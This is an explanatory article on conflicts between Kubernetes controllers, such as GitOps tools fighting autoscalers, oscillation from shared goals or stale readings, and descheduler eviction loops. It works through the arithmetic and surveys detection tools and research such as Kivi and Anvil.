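# When automated controllers share a cluster: conflict, coordination, and what it shows about AI agents with clashing goals

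## What is a controller, and why do several share one cluster?

A computing cluster is a group of machines that software manages as one pool, so nobody has to choose by hand which machine runs which program. Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014, is the most widely used system for managing clusters. Controllers do most of the work in Kubernetes. Each controller is a small program that watches one part of the cluster, compares its current state with the state someone has specified, and acts to correct any difference. Many controllers run in a cluster at once, and they usually work together well enough that users can forget about them. But sometimes two controllers that each work as designed make conflicting changes, which can waste machines or cause an outage.

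The machines in a cluster are called nodes. Programs run on them in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is the pod, one or more containers that together form one copy of a program. An online shop might run its checkout service as three identical pods on three nodes, so that sales can continue if one machine breaks.

For each pod, node or service, Kubernetes keeps an object, a structured record made up of named settings called fields, such as the number of copies of a service. Most objects have two main parts, a spec and a status. A user or another program writes the desired state in the spec, and the system records the observed state in the status as it runs. The *Overview* in the Kubernetes documentation describes an object as a "record of intent", meaning that once the object exists, the system keeps working to make the cluster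 match it.

All these objects sit in one data store, which every controller reads and writes through a component called the API server. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the API server stores objects and notifies the programs watching them, but does not decide what should run. Omega, an earlier cluster manager at Google, gave trusted components direct access to the store. According to *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an article by Google engineers on the company's three successive systems, Kubernetes instead requires all access to go through the API server, which applies validation and policy checks. The cluster's shared state is the set of objects and settings that more than one controller can read and change.

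### One loop, step by step

A controller is usually compared to a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and turns the heating on or off to bring it to that temperature. Kubernetes' *Controllers* uses this comparison to introduce the reconciliation loop, the cycle of observing, comparing and acting that a controller repeats indefinitely.

Suppose an engineer submits a Deployment, an object that describes an application, and sets its replicas field to three. Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview* lays out the chain that follows:

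1. The Deployment controller finds a Deployment without a matching ReplicaSet, an object whose job is to hold a number of identical pods, and creates one.
2. The ReplicaSet controller finds a ReplicaSet that specifies three pods and a cluster that contains none of them. It creates three pod objects, which at this point are only records.
3. The scheduler finds three pods with no node and writes the name of a node into each.
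4. On each chosen node, a program called the kubelet finds a pod assigned to its machine and starts the containers.

Now one pod dies. (If only a container inside the pod had crashed, the kubelet would normally have restarted it in place.) The ReplicaSet controller counts two pods instead of the three in the spec, and creates another pod object. The scheduler assigns the new pod to a node, and the kubelet on that node starts it, which brings the count back to three. Each controller changes an object, and the next one responds to that change without being given an order. The Google engineers call this "control through choreography".

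The ReplicaSet controller reacted to the number of pods, and the notice that one had died only prompted it to check. Engineers call this level-based control, as opposed to edge-based control, which responds to each event separately. If the controller crashes and two pods die before it restarts, an edge-based program that missed both notices has nothing to respond to, while a level-based one counts one pod and creates two, without needing a record of what happened while it was down. *KEP-2527*, a Kubernetes design proposal, describes a similar long-standing test for an object's status, which is whether the system could rebuild the whole status from observation if someone erased it.

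This robustness depends on the controller checking everything it is responsible for. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma et al., 2024) describes a controller for ZooKeeper, a coordination service, that had to create a network service, then a configuration object, then the application itself. If the controller crashed after the first step and restarted, its code treated the existing network service as proof that the configuration object existed too, so it skipped creating that object on every later pass of the loop.

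Ignoring history makes a controller robust, but it also leads the controller to undo deliberate changes. It cannot tell a pod that crashed from one that an engineer deleted on purpose, because both leave a count of two, so it responds to both in the same way. FINOS's *Declarative Workload Orchestration*, part of a catalogue of security threats, warns that a controller with too much access can restore an unsafe setting after an engineer has fixed it by hand.

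Sun and colleagues built this persistence into their definition of a correct controller, which they call eventually stable reconciliation. A controller must make progress, meaning that it eventually brings the cluster to the desired state, and it must provide stability, meaning that it keeps the cluster there. In temporal logic, for every description *d* of a desired state:

□( □desire(*d*) ⇒ ◇□match(*d*) )

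Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". If the desired state stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and stays that way.

Suppose two controllers share a cluster and have fixed descriptions *d*₁ and *d*₂ that cannot both hold. If both controllers met the definition, the cluster would match both descriptions from some point on, which is impossible. At least one controller must therefore fail to meet it, even if its code has no bug. Whether a controller is correct in this sense depends partly on the other controllers in the cluster, so Sun and colleagues had to include assumptions about them in their proofs.

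### The autoscaler and its neighbours

In the example above a person chose the number three. Often another controller chooses it. The horizontal autoscaler adds pods when a service is busy and removes them when it is quiet, and it will serve as the running example from here on. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its rule:

desired = ceil(current pods × measured ÷ target)

The measured value is usually the pods' average use of processor time, as a percentage of what they have requested, and "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. If a service has 4 pods running at 90% and the target is 60%, the rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so the autoscaler raises the number of pods to six. If the total load stays the same, six pods share what four carried before, and the average falls to 60%. The rule then gives six again, so the number of pods stops changing.

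By default the autoscaler runs this calculation every 15 seconds. It does nothing if the measured value is within 10% of the target. Without that tolerance, 4 pods at 63%, three percentage points above target, would give 4.2, which rounds up to a fifth pod. Before removing pods, it uses the highest number it calculated in the last five minutes, so that a short lull does not shut down pods that it would soon need again.

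The autoscaler changes the replicas field of the Deployment and leaves the rest, including creating pods, to the controllers already described. This is a sensible division of labour, since the autoscaler only has to respond to demand. It also means that the ReplicaSet controller's desired state may be another controller's output, recalculated four times a minute, rather than something a person asked for.

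The scheduler picks a node for each new pod and does not move the pod afterwards. The optional descheduler evicts pods whose placement no longer follows its rules, so that the scheduler can place their replacements better. GitOps tools keep the cluster's intended settings in a version-controlled repository, usually Git, and reapply them when the live cluster differs.

### Many goals and no common one

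Google's engineers favour dividing this work among several controllers. In Borg, the first of their three systems, every change went through a single master. They argue that central orchestration may be easier to build at first but becomes brittle over time, especially when unforeseen errors arise. Small controllers can fail and restart individually, and they are easier to write. Kubebuilder's *Good Practices*, the guidance that comes with a popular toolkit for building controllers, advises giving each kind of object its own controller. Outside developers have also written controllers to extend Kubernetes, and Sun and colleagues put the number of these extensions in the thousands.

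Much of the time the division holds. For instance, Deployments and Jobs (objects for tasks that run once and finish) both lead to the creation of pods, but labels on the pods keep the Job controller from deleting those that belong to a Deployment. Some quantities, however, are affected by several controllers. Liu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Kivi*, a study of how controllers interact, point out that the number of running copies of a service depends on the deployment controller, the autoscaler, the scheduler, the descheduler and events such as node failures. Different teams may have configured these controllers with different aims. The controllers share their state through the API server, but they have, in the paper's words, "no agreed-upon notion of a globally desired goal state".

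The API server stores every controller's desired state, but it doesn't combine these states or check that they are compatible. Gateway API's *API Design Guide*, from a Kubernetes subproject that deals with network traffic, notes that the server guarantees consistency for only one object at a time, and that controllers must handle mismatches between objects themselves.

According to the project's documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, and this does not matter as long as the controllers are running and able to make useful changes. That seems right for a busy cluster with a changing load, but it depends on what counts as useful. Two controllers that undo each other's work are both running, and each makes changes that are useful by its own standard.

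### Goal conflict and interference

A pair of controllers can fail to settle for two reasons. In a goal conflict, no reachable state satisfies both controllers. In interference, such a state exists, but the order or timing of their actions keeps them from reaching it.

Liu and colleagues describe a case of goal conflict. A Deployment specified ten pods on a cluster of five nodes. Some nodes were "spot" machines, which the cloud provider can take back, and the rest were ordinary "on-demand" machines. One rule called for spreading the pods evenly over the five nodes, and another for spreading them evenly over the two machine types, with no two groups differing by more than one pod. The scheduler treated these rules as preferences and placed all ten pods as best it could, but the descheduler treated them as binding.

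No placement of ten pods can meet both rules. Spreading them evenly over five nodes puts two on each, so each type of machine holds an even number of pods, but spreading them evenly over the two types puts five on each, which is odd. Each controller's goal is attainable without the other's. Ten pods can run if they are spread unevenly, and two pods, one on each type of machine, would satisfy the descheduler's rules. Together, the controllers evicted and replaced pods in an endless cycle.

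Sun and colleagues had to deal with a case of interference in their proofs. Kubernetes has a built-in controller for StatefulSets, objects that describe applications which keep data. It regularly writes the current condition of the running copies into the StatefulSet object. If a ZooKeeper controller tries to change the number of copies in the same object at the same moment, only one of the two updates can succeed. The controllers' goals are compatible, because an object with the new number and an up-to-date status would satisfy both. But with bad enough luck, the ZooKeeper controller's update could fail every time. To prove that it eventually succeeds, Sun and colleagues assumed that the built-in controller at some point stops writing for long enough for the update to go through.

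The two failures can look alike from the outside, since in both a controller keeps acting without reaching its goal. They differ in whether there is any state in which both controllers would stop acting. If there is, the controllers may be able to reach it by taking turns or reading fresher data. Otherwise, better timing cannot help, and someone has to change a goal or decide which goal takes priority.

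Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers caused by asynchrony, concurrency and failures. Many were still unresolved, and proposed fixes were often rejected because they would break existing software or slow it down. Liu and colleagues collected 16 failures caused by interactions among controllers, their settings and outside events. Because both studies collected known cases, they provide little evidence of how often such failures happen.

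### Why controllers are useful for studying conflict

Conflicts between people, firms or states are hard to study partly because the parties' aims are uncertain, and the parties may have reasons to misstate them. Conflicts between controllers mostly avoid this problem, because a controller's goal is in its code and in the specs it reads. Controllers can also leave a record of their actions. ApeiroRA's *From desired state to the status of a resource* (2025), documentation for a cloud architecture project, describes how they can publish Events that record the differences they detected and what they did in response. This makes controllers easier to study than AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools that read and change things outside them. Even when an agent's instructions are on file, there is no record of how it interpreted them.

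*Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents Sieve, a tool that distorts a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares how the cluster's state changes with and without the distortion. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. The method works because everything a controller does shows up as a change in the cluster's state. Sun's dissertation (2025) makes the more general point that very different controllers can all be described by how that state changes over time, so one form of specification can cover them.

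In the case of the ten pods, the settings show that the scheduler treated the spreading rules as preferences and the descheduler treated them as requirements. They do not show which the engineers meant, or whether anyone had noticed the difference. The failure itself can be studied in a small cluster. Liu and colleagues searched for the smallest setup that would reproduce each of eight failures, including this one, and none needed more than three nodes and six pods.

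## What happens when two controllers want different values for the same setting?

A goal conflict is easiest to see when two controllers set the same field to different values. Suppose controller A's desired value is 3 and controller B's is 10. When A finds the field at 10, it changes it to 3. B then changes it back to 10, A changes it to 3 again, and the cycle continues. Two controllers that repeatedly overwrite the same field in this way are in a controller fight.

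When two controllers keep overwriting each other's values, every write can succeed. The API server accepts both 3 and 10 because both are valid numbers of pods, and each controller corrects the difference it found. A level-based controller also doesn't need to count its corrections, so it handles the hundredth the same way as the first. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4*, a support case, describes an autoscaler with a minimum of two pods and a GitOps tool that kept resetting the number to one. Pods started and stopped in an endless cycle, and the autoscaler showed no errors.

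### Three pods or ten

The Kubernetes guidance on autoscaling warns about this pairing. If the file that describes a Deployment still contains a replicas value, applying a change to the file resets the number of pods to that value.

Suppose the file in Git specifies 3 pods, the current load needs 10, and a GitOps tool resets the number to 3 every 180 seconds. That is the longest default interval between scheduled syncs in Argo CD, a widely used GitOps tool. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* gives the default interval as 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds.

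The autoscaler cannot always reach its target in one step. By default, it can add up to four pods or at most double the current number every 15 seconds, whichever allows more. From 3 pods, doubling allows 6 and adding four allows 7, so the first step goes to 7. From 7, doubling allows 14, so the second step reaches the target of 10.

To work out the effect of this conflict, assume that the load is constant and the autoscaler calculates at every check that 10 pods are needed. Assume also that its first check comes a full 15 seconds after each reset, and that the limit on adding pods has renewed by the following check. Finally, assume that the nodes have room for the pods, which start and stop instantly.

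| Seconds after reset | Pods running | Pods missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 3 | 7 |
| 15–30 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–180 | 10 | 0 |

The service is short of pods for 30 of every 180 seconds, or 10 minutes an hour. For half of that time, three pods handle a load meant for ten. Each reset deletes seven pods, which the autoscaler then replaces. With 20 resets an hour, the cluster deletes and replaces 140 pods every hour, although the load never changes.

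The most generous of these assumptions is that pods start instantly. If a new pod needs 30 seconds before it can serve traffic, the shortage lasts 60 seconds per cycle, or 20 minutes an hour. If pods did start instantly and the autoscaler checked immediately after each reset, the shortage would halve from 10 minutes an hour to 5. The shortage also depends on the limit on adding pods. Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019), the design proposal for these settings, suggested periods of 60 seconds, where the current default is 15. With 60-second periods, the service would not get its last three pods until 75 seconds after each reset.

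The autoscaler's five-minute delay before removing pods doesn't help here, because it smooths out only the autoscaler's own calculations, and another program is removing the pods.

A faster GitOps tool makes the conflict worse. Argo CD's self-heal option corrects a changed field after five seconds by default, without waiting for the next scheduled sync. The autoscaler would raise the number to 7, Argo CD would return it to 3 before the autoscaler's next check, and the service would never reach 10. The cluster would create and destroy four pods every 15 seconds, or 960 an hour. Argo CD can also lengthen the wait between repeated self-heals. In its sample configuration, the wait starts at two seconds and triples each time, up to five minutes. With five-minute waits, the service has its ten pods most of the time, but the conflict still destroys about 84 pods an hour.

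### A service replaced every six minutes

In *When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (June 2026), an engineer describes two controllers that set different numbers of copies for the same production service. To save money, the team had configured KEDA, an autoscaler, to remove every copy when the service was idle, but the configuration in Git still specified one. KEDA removed the copy after an idle period, Argo CD restored it to match Git, and the cycle repeated every six minutes.

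The Deployment's events showed that the service was repeatedly scaling from 1 replica to 0 and back. The application's logs had looked like those of a crash, with a clean start every six minutes and then no error or normal shutdown message, as if something kept killing the process. But when a container crashes and restarts inside its pod, Kubernetes keeps the pod's name and raises its restart count. Here every cycle produced a pod with a new name and a restart count of zero, which ruled out that kind of crash.

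The team had anticipated the problem and put a rule in its Git repository to make Argo CD ignore differences in the number of copies. But the rule was part of the Application object, which specifies what Argo CD deploys and from where. Someone had installed that object by hand, and nothing kept it up to date. Argo CD updated only what was below the object, so the KEDA setting reached production without the accompanying rule.

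The engineers added the missing rule to the live Application object, which stopped Argo CD from reversing KEDA's changes. They also raised KEDA's minimum to one copy, because the service was about to open to the public and they didn't want its first visitor to wait for a pod to start. Finally, they created a parent application that deploys the Application objects from Git, so that nobody would have to remember to install later changes to those objects.

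Raising the minimum alone would have stopped the six-minute cycle, but only while the service was quiet. If the rule was still missing when traffic led KEDA to add a second pod, Argo CD would have started removing it again. The account therefore treats the new minimum as preparation for the launch, separate from the fix.

The two controllers' goals conflicted because a service cannot run zero copies and one copy at the same time. The engineers had already agreed that KEDA should set the number, but they had configured only one of the two controllers accordingly.

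### Detecting a fight by its speed

Config Sync, Google's GitOps tool for Kubernetes, reports an error for a possible fight between controllers when a managed object receives more than five updates in a minute, according to Google Cloud. During a fight, two numbers stored with the object usually rise rapidly: its generation, which goes up when the desired state changes, and its resource version, which changes with every write. An engineer can compare successive versions of the object to see which field is alternating. According to the June account, the engineer can find the other writer by listing the programs that have written to the object's fields. Kubernetes also uses this record for server-side apply, its method of tracking who owns each field.

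The code's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *fight* (2025), describes a detector that estimates how often each object needs updating and compares the estimate with an adjustable threshold. A threshold of five updates a minute misses slow fights. In the worked example, the replicas field changes three times in 180 seconds, or once a minute on average, yet the service still spends a sixth of its time with too few pods. The service in the June account changed only twice in six minutes.

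Slow fights are common enough that users have asked for a separate alert. Red Hat's *Alert for constantly syncing GitOps applications*, a feature request, describes objects that change every few minutes because Argo CD and another tool both manage them. It proposes an alert when an application syncs more than five times in 30 minutes, and the tracker lists the request as unresolved. The worked example, with ten resets in 30 minutes, would trigger this alert, but the June fight, with about five, might not. The alert would also go off if a team deployed six new versions in half an hour, even if no controllers were fighting.

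Rapid updates can also occur without competing goals. Google Cloud's *Config Sync known issues* explains that Config Sync can appear to fight with itself when a file in Git sets an optional field to its default value, such as an empty string. Deleting the field from the file fixes the problem without changing the intended setting.

A threshold of this kind will not catch a single overwrite. *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* describes running Argo CD alongside kube-green, a tool that shuts services down on a schedule. At 20:00 kube-green scaled a Deployment to zero. Within five seconds Argo CD had scaled it back up, and no error appeared anywhere. Kube-green acts only at its scheduled times, so it did not try again, and its records still listed the service as asleep. This was a silent override, in which one actor undoes another's change and neither receives an error. It could recur every working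 day and leave the service running all night, with no rapid updates after the first five seconds.

A detector can't just flag every reversal, because these tools are meant to reverse changes. Google Cloud's *Prevent config drift* explains that self-healing is always on in Config Sync. An engineer's unauthorised edit is much the same for Config Sync as kube-green's scheduled shutdown, since both depart from Git. Checking at 20:10 whether the service is still at zero would be a more direct test, but someone would have to know what kube-green was supposed to achieve.

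The autoscaler does not always try to change the value back. If the file in Git specified 0 pods instead of 3, and the autoscaler's minimum was above zero, the autoscaler would treat the zero as an instruction to stop scaling. It would record in its status that scaling was inactive and leave the number alone until someone changed it. In the online discussion *HPA and ArgoCD*, a KEDA user reported a similar message. A reply suggested that Argo CD's automatic sync was probably interfering and advised that only one controller should manage the number of pods.

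### What the remedies settle

Google's first suggestion for ending a fight is to change the value in Git to match the other controller's. This is the only remedy on its list that gives both controllers the same goal, and it suits settings that don't change. For example, Config Sync can appear to fight Config Connector, which manages Google Cloud resources through Kubernetes, over a storage bucket when the file in Git omits an optional condition. Adding the value "ANY" to the file ends the fight. The remedy doesn't suit a setting controlled by an autoscaler, which changes the value with the load. If someone writes 10 into Git at midday and the load needs only 4 pods at night, the fight resumes, with the GitOps tool now adding the pods that the autoscaler removes.

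The second option is to remove the field from the file in Git and let the other controller manage it. Kubernetes recommends this for services with an autoscaler. However, the default number of pods is 1, so deleting the field and applying the file can shut down every pod but one. To avoid this, an engineer can remove the value from the cluster's stored record of the last applied file before removing it from the file itself.

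Giving up the field ends the conflict whether or not 10 is the right number. The 3 in Git may have been a starting value that nobody meant to keep, or it may have been a deliberate limit, perhaps because of the budget or because a database could not take more connections. If it was a limit, it disappears along with the field unless someone sets it as the autoscaler's maximum.

Google also suggests disabling or uninstalling the other controller. In the worked example, removing the autoscaler would leave the service with three pods all the time, so it would be short of capacity for the whole hour instead of ten minutes. The conflict was wasteful, but it gave users most of the capacity they needed. The number of updates doesn't reflect this loss of capacity, so by that measure removing the autoscaler would look like a complete success.

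Another option is to take the whole object out of Git and manage it by hand, or with a controller that allows changes by others. A team can also keep the object in Git and add an annotation, a note attached to the object, that makes Config Sync ignore changes made in the cluster. Both approaches determine whose changes last, but the annotation has not always worked reliably. Google lists a bug, first identified in version 1.7.0 and fixed in 1.21.0, that caused Config Sync to apply the declared configuration anyway and possibly overwrite the object.

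The last remedy on the list is for teams that can change the other controller's code. Google advises them to have the controller patch the object, which sends only the fields it needs to change, instead of updating the whole object. This works if those fields aren't in Git. A controller that replaces a whole object can change other fields by accident, and Config Sync then changes them back. Patching prevents these accidental conflicts, but not conflicts over a field that both controllers are meant to set, such as the number of pods.

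*The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* compares five fixes for the kube-green case and concludes that none of them makes the two controllers agree. Most restrict what Argo CD may correct, or when. One blocks Argo CD's syncs from 19:59 until just after kube-green wakes the service at 07:00. Another makes Argo CD ignore the replicas field, so raising the number from 3 to 5 in Git has no effect.

The most ambitious fix changes the desired state. A plugin reads kube-green's schedule and rewrites the configuration before Argo CD compares it with the cluster, to specify 0 pods at night and 3 during the day. If someone starts the service by hand at 22:00, Argo CD shuts it down again, as kube-green's schedule requires. Something has to trigger the plugin at 20:00 and again at 07:00, because Argo CD normally assumes that an unchanged commit produces an unchanged configuration and may reuse the old result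 for up to a day. This fix is closer to an agreement than the engineer's verdict suggests, since a single description now covers both the schedule and the daytime number. It also makes kube-green redundant for that Deployment, because Argo CD now does the scaling.

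## How can controllers go in circles without touching the same setting?

In the conflicts described so far, two controllers wrote different values to the same field. Controllers can also keep a cluster from settling when each writes only to its own field, if both fields affect a quantity that both controllers measure. An engineer who looks for a field with two writers won't find this kind of conflict.

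### Two controllers with the same goal

Controllers can go in circles even when they have the same goal. Suppose a service runs as two Deployments, each with its own controller. Both controllers count the pods across the two Deployments and aim for a total of 10. At first there are 4 pods, two in each Deployment. Both controllers detect a shortage of six at the same time, and each adds six pods to its own Deployment, which brings the total to 16. Both then detect six pods too many, and each removes six. The total returns to 4, and it will keep swinging between 4 and 16 for as long as both controllers run.

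To see when this happens, let *e* be the error, meaning the current total minus the target. Suppose *n* controllers act at the same time and each corrects a fraction *k* of the error, which engineers call the controller's gain. Each controller changes the total by −*ke*, so after one round:

new error = *e* − *nke* = (1 − *nk*)*e*

Each round multiplies the error by (1 − *nk*). The error shrinks only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so *nk* must be between 0 and 2. If *nk* is between 1 and 2, the total overshoots the target each time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, the error changes sign each round but stays the same size, as in the example, where *n* = 2 and *k* = 1. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, until the total hits a limit.

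If each of the two controllers corrected half the error, each would add three pods and the total would reach 10 in one step. But adding two more controllers of the same kind would raise *nk* from 1 to 2, and the total would again swing between 4 and 16, even though nobody had changed the original pair.

This is interference, because a total of 10 would satisfy every controller. If they took turns and recounted the pods before acting, the first would add six and the others would have nothing to do.

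The horizontal autoscaler's rule avoids this trap. It multiplies the autoscaler's own number of pods by the ratio of measured to target use. Suppose two autoscalers have two pods each, and the four pods share the load evenly and run at 150% of their requested processor time, against a target of 60%. The ratio is 2.5, so each autoscaler goes from 2 pods to 5, for a total of 10. Each corrects only its own share of the shortage, so together they add the six pods needed.

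### Old measurements

A single controller can also oscillate if it acts on out-of-date readings. Suppose a controller has a target of 10 pods and a gain of 1, meaning it corrects the whole measured gap each round, but its count is always one round old. It reads 4 pods and adds six, which makes 10. Its next reading is still 4, so it adds six more. The total runs 4, 10, 16, 16, 10, 4, 4, 10 and keeps repeating. With an up-to-date count, it would have stopped at 10.

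With a delay of one round, the error follows a different rule:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *nk* × *e*(*t* − 1)

Trying a solution of the form λ^*t* gives λ² − λ + *nk* = 0. When *nk* is below ¼, the error always dies out. When *nk* is above ¼, the two roots are complex numbers of equal size. Their product is *nk*, so each has size √(*nk*), and the error dies out only if *nk* is below 1. The delay therefore halves the limit on *nk* from 2 to 1. Two controllers that each correct half the error would settle in one step with fresh counts, but with the delay they cycle forever.

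New pods cause such a delay because they take time to start and share the load. Kubernetes's horizontal autoscaler allows for this when it adds pods. In the earlier example of 4 pods at 90% and a target of 60%, the autoscaler requests two more. At its next check, the new pods have not started and the old ones are still at 90%. The autoscaler counts the two unready pods as using nothing, which gives an average of 4 × 90 ÷ 6 = 60%, so it leaves the number at six. If it assumed all six pods were at 90%, it would increase the number to nine.

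This correction works only if the autoscaler can identify which readings to discount. Liu and colleagues describe a Deployment whose pods used all their requested processor time while starting and much less afterwards. In this case, which involved more than 150 pods, the autoscaler treated the start-up work as demand and quickly added pods up to its maximum. The extra pods used resources without serving real traffic, and the autoscaler removed them slowly. By default, the autoscaler now ignores a pod's processor use in its first five minutes unless the pod was ready for the whole measurement. Kubernetes also advises engineers to make pods report ready only after the start-up peak has passed.

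Delay does more harm when several controllers run at similar speeds. Suppose a correction takes 30 seconds to show up in the measurements. If one controller checks every 15 seconds and another every hour, the fast one has normally finished adjusting before the slow one checks, so they effectively take turns. If both check every 15 seconds, each acts before the other's correction is visible, and the two corrections add up as they did in the first example.

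Sometimes the loops are linked by a resource that nobody thought of as shared. In another failure that Liu and colleagues collected, a system component became unavailable, and the logging programs on the nodes all became active and together used so many resources that nodes reported an unhealthy status. The scheduler moved the work to a healthy node, which then became unhealthy too, while the nodes it had left recovered and could receive the work again.

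### Two autoscalers that cannot both stop

Better timing would have helped in those examples, but it does not help when two controllers have incompatible goals, which can happen even when they write to different fields.

The vertical autoscaler is an add-on that changes how much processor time and memory each pod requests, which is the amount Kubernetes sets aside for the pod. The horizontal autoscaler usually measures processor use as a percentage of that request, so changing the request also changes the measurement.

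In a simplified version, the vertical autoscaler always sets the request to 1.15 times what the pod is using. The pod then uses about 87% of its request (1 ÷ 1.15), whatever the load. If the horizontal autoscaler's target is 70%, it multiplies the number of pods by 87 ÷ 70, or about 1.24, and rounds up.

Suppose the service always needs 7 processor cores in total. It starts with 10 pods that each request one core, so usage is at 70% and the horizontal autoscaler makes no changes. Then someone turns on the vertical autoscaler.

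| Pods | Cores used per pod | New request per pod | Use as share of request | Pods by the horizontal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.805 | 87% | 13 |
| 13 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 87% | 17 |
| 17 | 0.412 | 0.474 | 87% | 22 |
| 22 | 0.318 | 0.366 | 87% | 28 |

Each time the horizontal autoscaler adds pods, CPU use briefly falls close enough to its target. With 13 pods and the old request of 0.805 cores, use falls to 67% of the request. But each pod is now using less CPU than before, so the vertical autoscaler lowers the requests and use returns to 87%. This percentage goes up and down even though the number of pods only rises and the request only falls.

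The climb ends when the horizontal autoscaler reaches its maximum. If that is 50 pods, the service runs five times as many copies as it did at the start, for the same load. The extra copies add little reserved processor time, since the total settles at about 8 cores after every adjustment, but each one adds other overhead. If every copy needs half a gigabyte of memory just to run, the 40 extra copies use 20 gigabytes.

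With a target of 90%, the same two controllers settle, because the ratio is then 87 ÷ 90, or about 0.97, which is within the horizontal autoscaler's 10% tolerance. In this model, any target between about 79% and 97% works. The engineers who chose 70% may have had good reasons, such as leaving room for sudden traffic, but neither controller would warn them that 70% is outside that range.

A lower limit on the request can also stop the climb, because the vertical autoscaler never recommends less than a configured minimum. If the minimum is 0.5 cores, the horizontal target of 70% works out to 0.35 cores per pod, so a load of 7 cores needs 20 pods. Both controllers stop there, with twice as many pods as before.

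### How the real vertical autoscaler differs

The real autoscaler also uses a 15% margin by default, but for processor time it adds the margin to the 90th percentile of past use, the level that use stays below 90% of the time. If use is perfectly steady, that level equals current use and the model above holds. More variable use leads to a higher request and lower average utilisation. For example, if the 90th percentile is a quarter above the average, the request is 1.15 × 1.25 = 1.44 times average use, and average utilisation is about 70%. The two autoscalers might run on such a service without conflict for months, until the traffic became steadier.

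Past usage data also slows the process. According to Microsoft's guidance, the component that calculates the recommendations keeps up to eight days of data. After the number of pods rises from 10 to 13, each pod uses less, but the older, higher readings still count. The request may therefore take days to fall, and the next step of the climb can't happen until it does. An engineer might see the service grow a little every few days and attribute the growth to traffic.

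According to Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler also calculates lower and upper bounds, responds when pods run out of memory, and changes running pods only when their requests differ from the recommendation by more than a set threshold. It can evict a pod so its replacement starts with the new request or, in newer clusters, change the request while the pod runs. In another mode it only publishes its recommendations, so the loop can't form unless a person applies them by hand.

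*Known limitations*, a page of the vertical autoscaler's documentation, advises against running the horizontal and vertical autoscalers on the same resource, whether processor time or memory, and Microsoft gives the same advice. But according to the guide for Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, people who understand how the two interact can combine them on the same metrics. The arithmetic supports both positions, since a target of 90% is safe and 70% is not, but Gardener's advice relies on someone having done the calculation.

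### A preference that another controller enforces

The endless eviction of the ten pods described earlier was a loop between controllers. The descheduler evicted a pod because its placement broke one of the two spreading rules. The Deployment's controllers then created a replacement, and the scheduler placed it as well as it could, but the placement still broke a rule.

For each spreading rule, Kubernetes lets users set how uneven a placement may be and what the scheduler should do if it can't comply. The scheduler leaves the pod unplaced if the rule is set to "DoNotSchedule". Under "ScheduleAnyway", it still places the pod but favours nodes that would reduce the unevenness.

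Liu and colleagues give a smaller example in which both rules were strict. A cluster had three nodes, two in one zone and one in another, and a Deployment of six pods had to be spread so that pod counts differed by at most one between nodes and between zones. Putting two pods on each node would place four in one zone and two in the other, so the scheduler placed five pods and left the sixth waiting. This is also a failure, but a stable one, and an engineer can find it by looking for the waiting pod. If the scheduler had treated the rules as preferences and no descheduler had been running, all six pods would have run, slightly unevenly. The endless loop occurs only when the scheduler allows an uneven placement and a descheduler evicts pods to correct it.

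Engineers can have good reasons to set up a descheduler this way. Red Hat's *Descheduler* documents a profile that also considers pods for eviction when they break a rule the scheduler treats as a preference. In one failure that Liu and colleagues collected, a node went down for maintenance and its pods moved elsewhere. When the node returned, nothing moved them back, and later node failures took out too many of the unevenly placed pods. A descheduler would have restored the balance. Enforcing a preference helps in cases like this, where a better placement has become available, but it causes a loop when none exists.

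The descheduler did not check which of these situations it was in. Liu and colleagues traced the loop to code in the descheduler that checks each spreading rule separately. If it had considered the rules together, it would have found that no placement satisfied both, and it would have left the pods alone. They reported this to the descheduler project as a defect. Fixing it would stop the evictions, but the pods would still be unevenly spread.

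### Searching for loops in advance

Liu and colleagues built Kivi to look for such failures before they occur in a cluster. They took their 16 known failures from a public collection, conference talks from 2017 to 2023, and problems mentioned in the official documentation. Five of the 16 involved oscillation, and eight of the 16 became test cases.

An ordinary test runs the controllers once and observes one order of events. Three controllers that take two steps each can act in 90 different orders, and with ten steps each there are more than five trillion. Kivi uses model checking, which explores every possible order in a simplified model of the system. Each controller and each type of event, such as a node failure, becomes a process in the model, and the cluster's objects become shared variables. An established program called SPIN then searches for any sequence that breaks a property the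 user chose, for example that a service never drops below a certain number of pods. If SPIN finds one, Kivi prints the steps that lead to the failure.

To keep the search manageable, Liu and colleagues left much out of their model, which represents the scheduler in 783 lines, compared with 3,826 in the source code. The model treats one pass of a controller's loop as a single step, so it misses failures that happen when another controller acts halfway through. It also reports an oscillation when, for instance, eviction and replacement have alternated three times, even though the cycle might have ended by itself. Liu and colleagues think three repetitions are worth a warning anyway.

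Even a simplified model becomes too large to search if the cluster is large. Kivi therefore starts with the smallest possible cluster and gradually adds nodes and pods. A cluster creates its pods and nodes from a few templates, so a conflict between settings should already show up in a small cluster. In the eight test cases, 3 nodes and 6 pods were always enough to reveal the failure. A loop between a node that repels certain pods and a pod assigned directly to that node needed only one node and one pod. Of the seven cases whose original reports gave a cluster size, six failed in a smaller cluster than the one reported.

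Kivi checked most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes, on a laptop. Without the gradual search, it ran out of time (more than 10,000 seconds) on clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. It found the right failure in all eight cases and reported no failures in the corrected versions. Liu and colleagues also reproduced seven of the cases on real Kubernetes clusters, all but the one involving an operating system crash. In the four cases without random events, the model's actions fully matched the real ones. For the start-up peak, the match was 81.6%, partly because the model omits the autoscaler's waiting period before removing pods.

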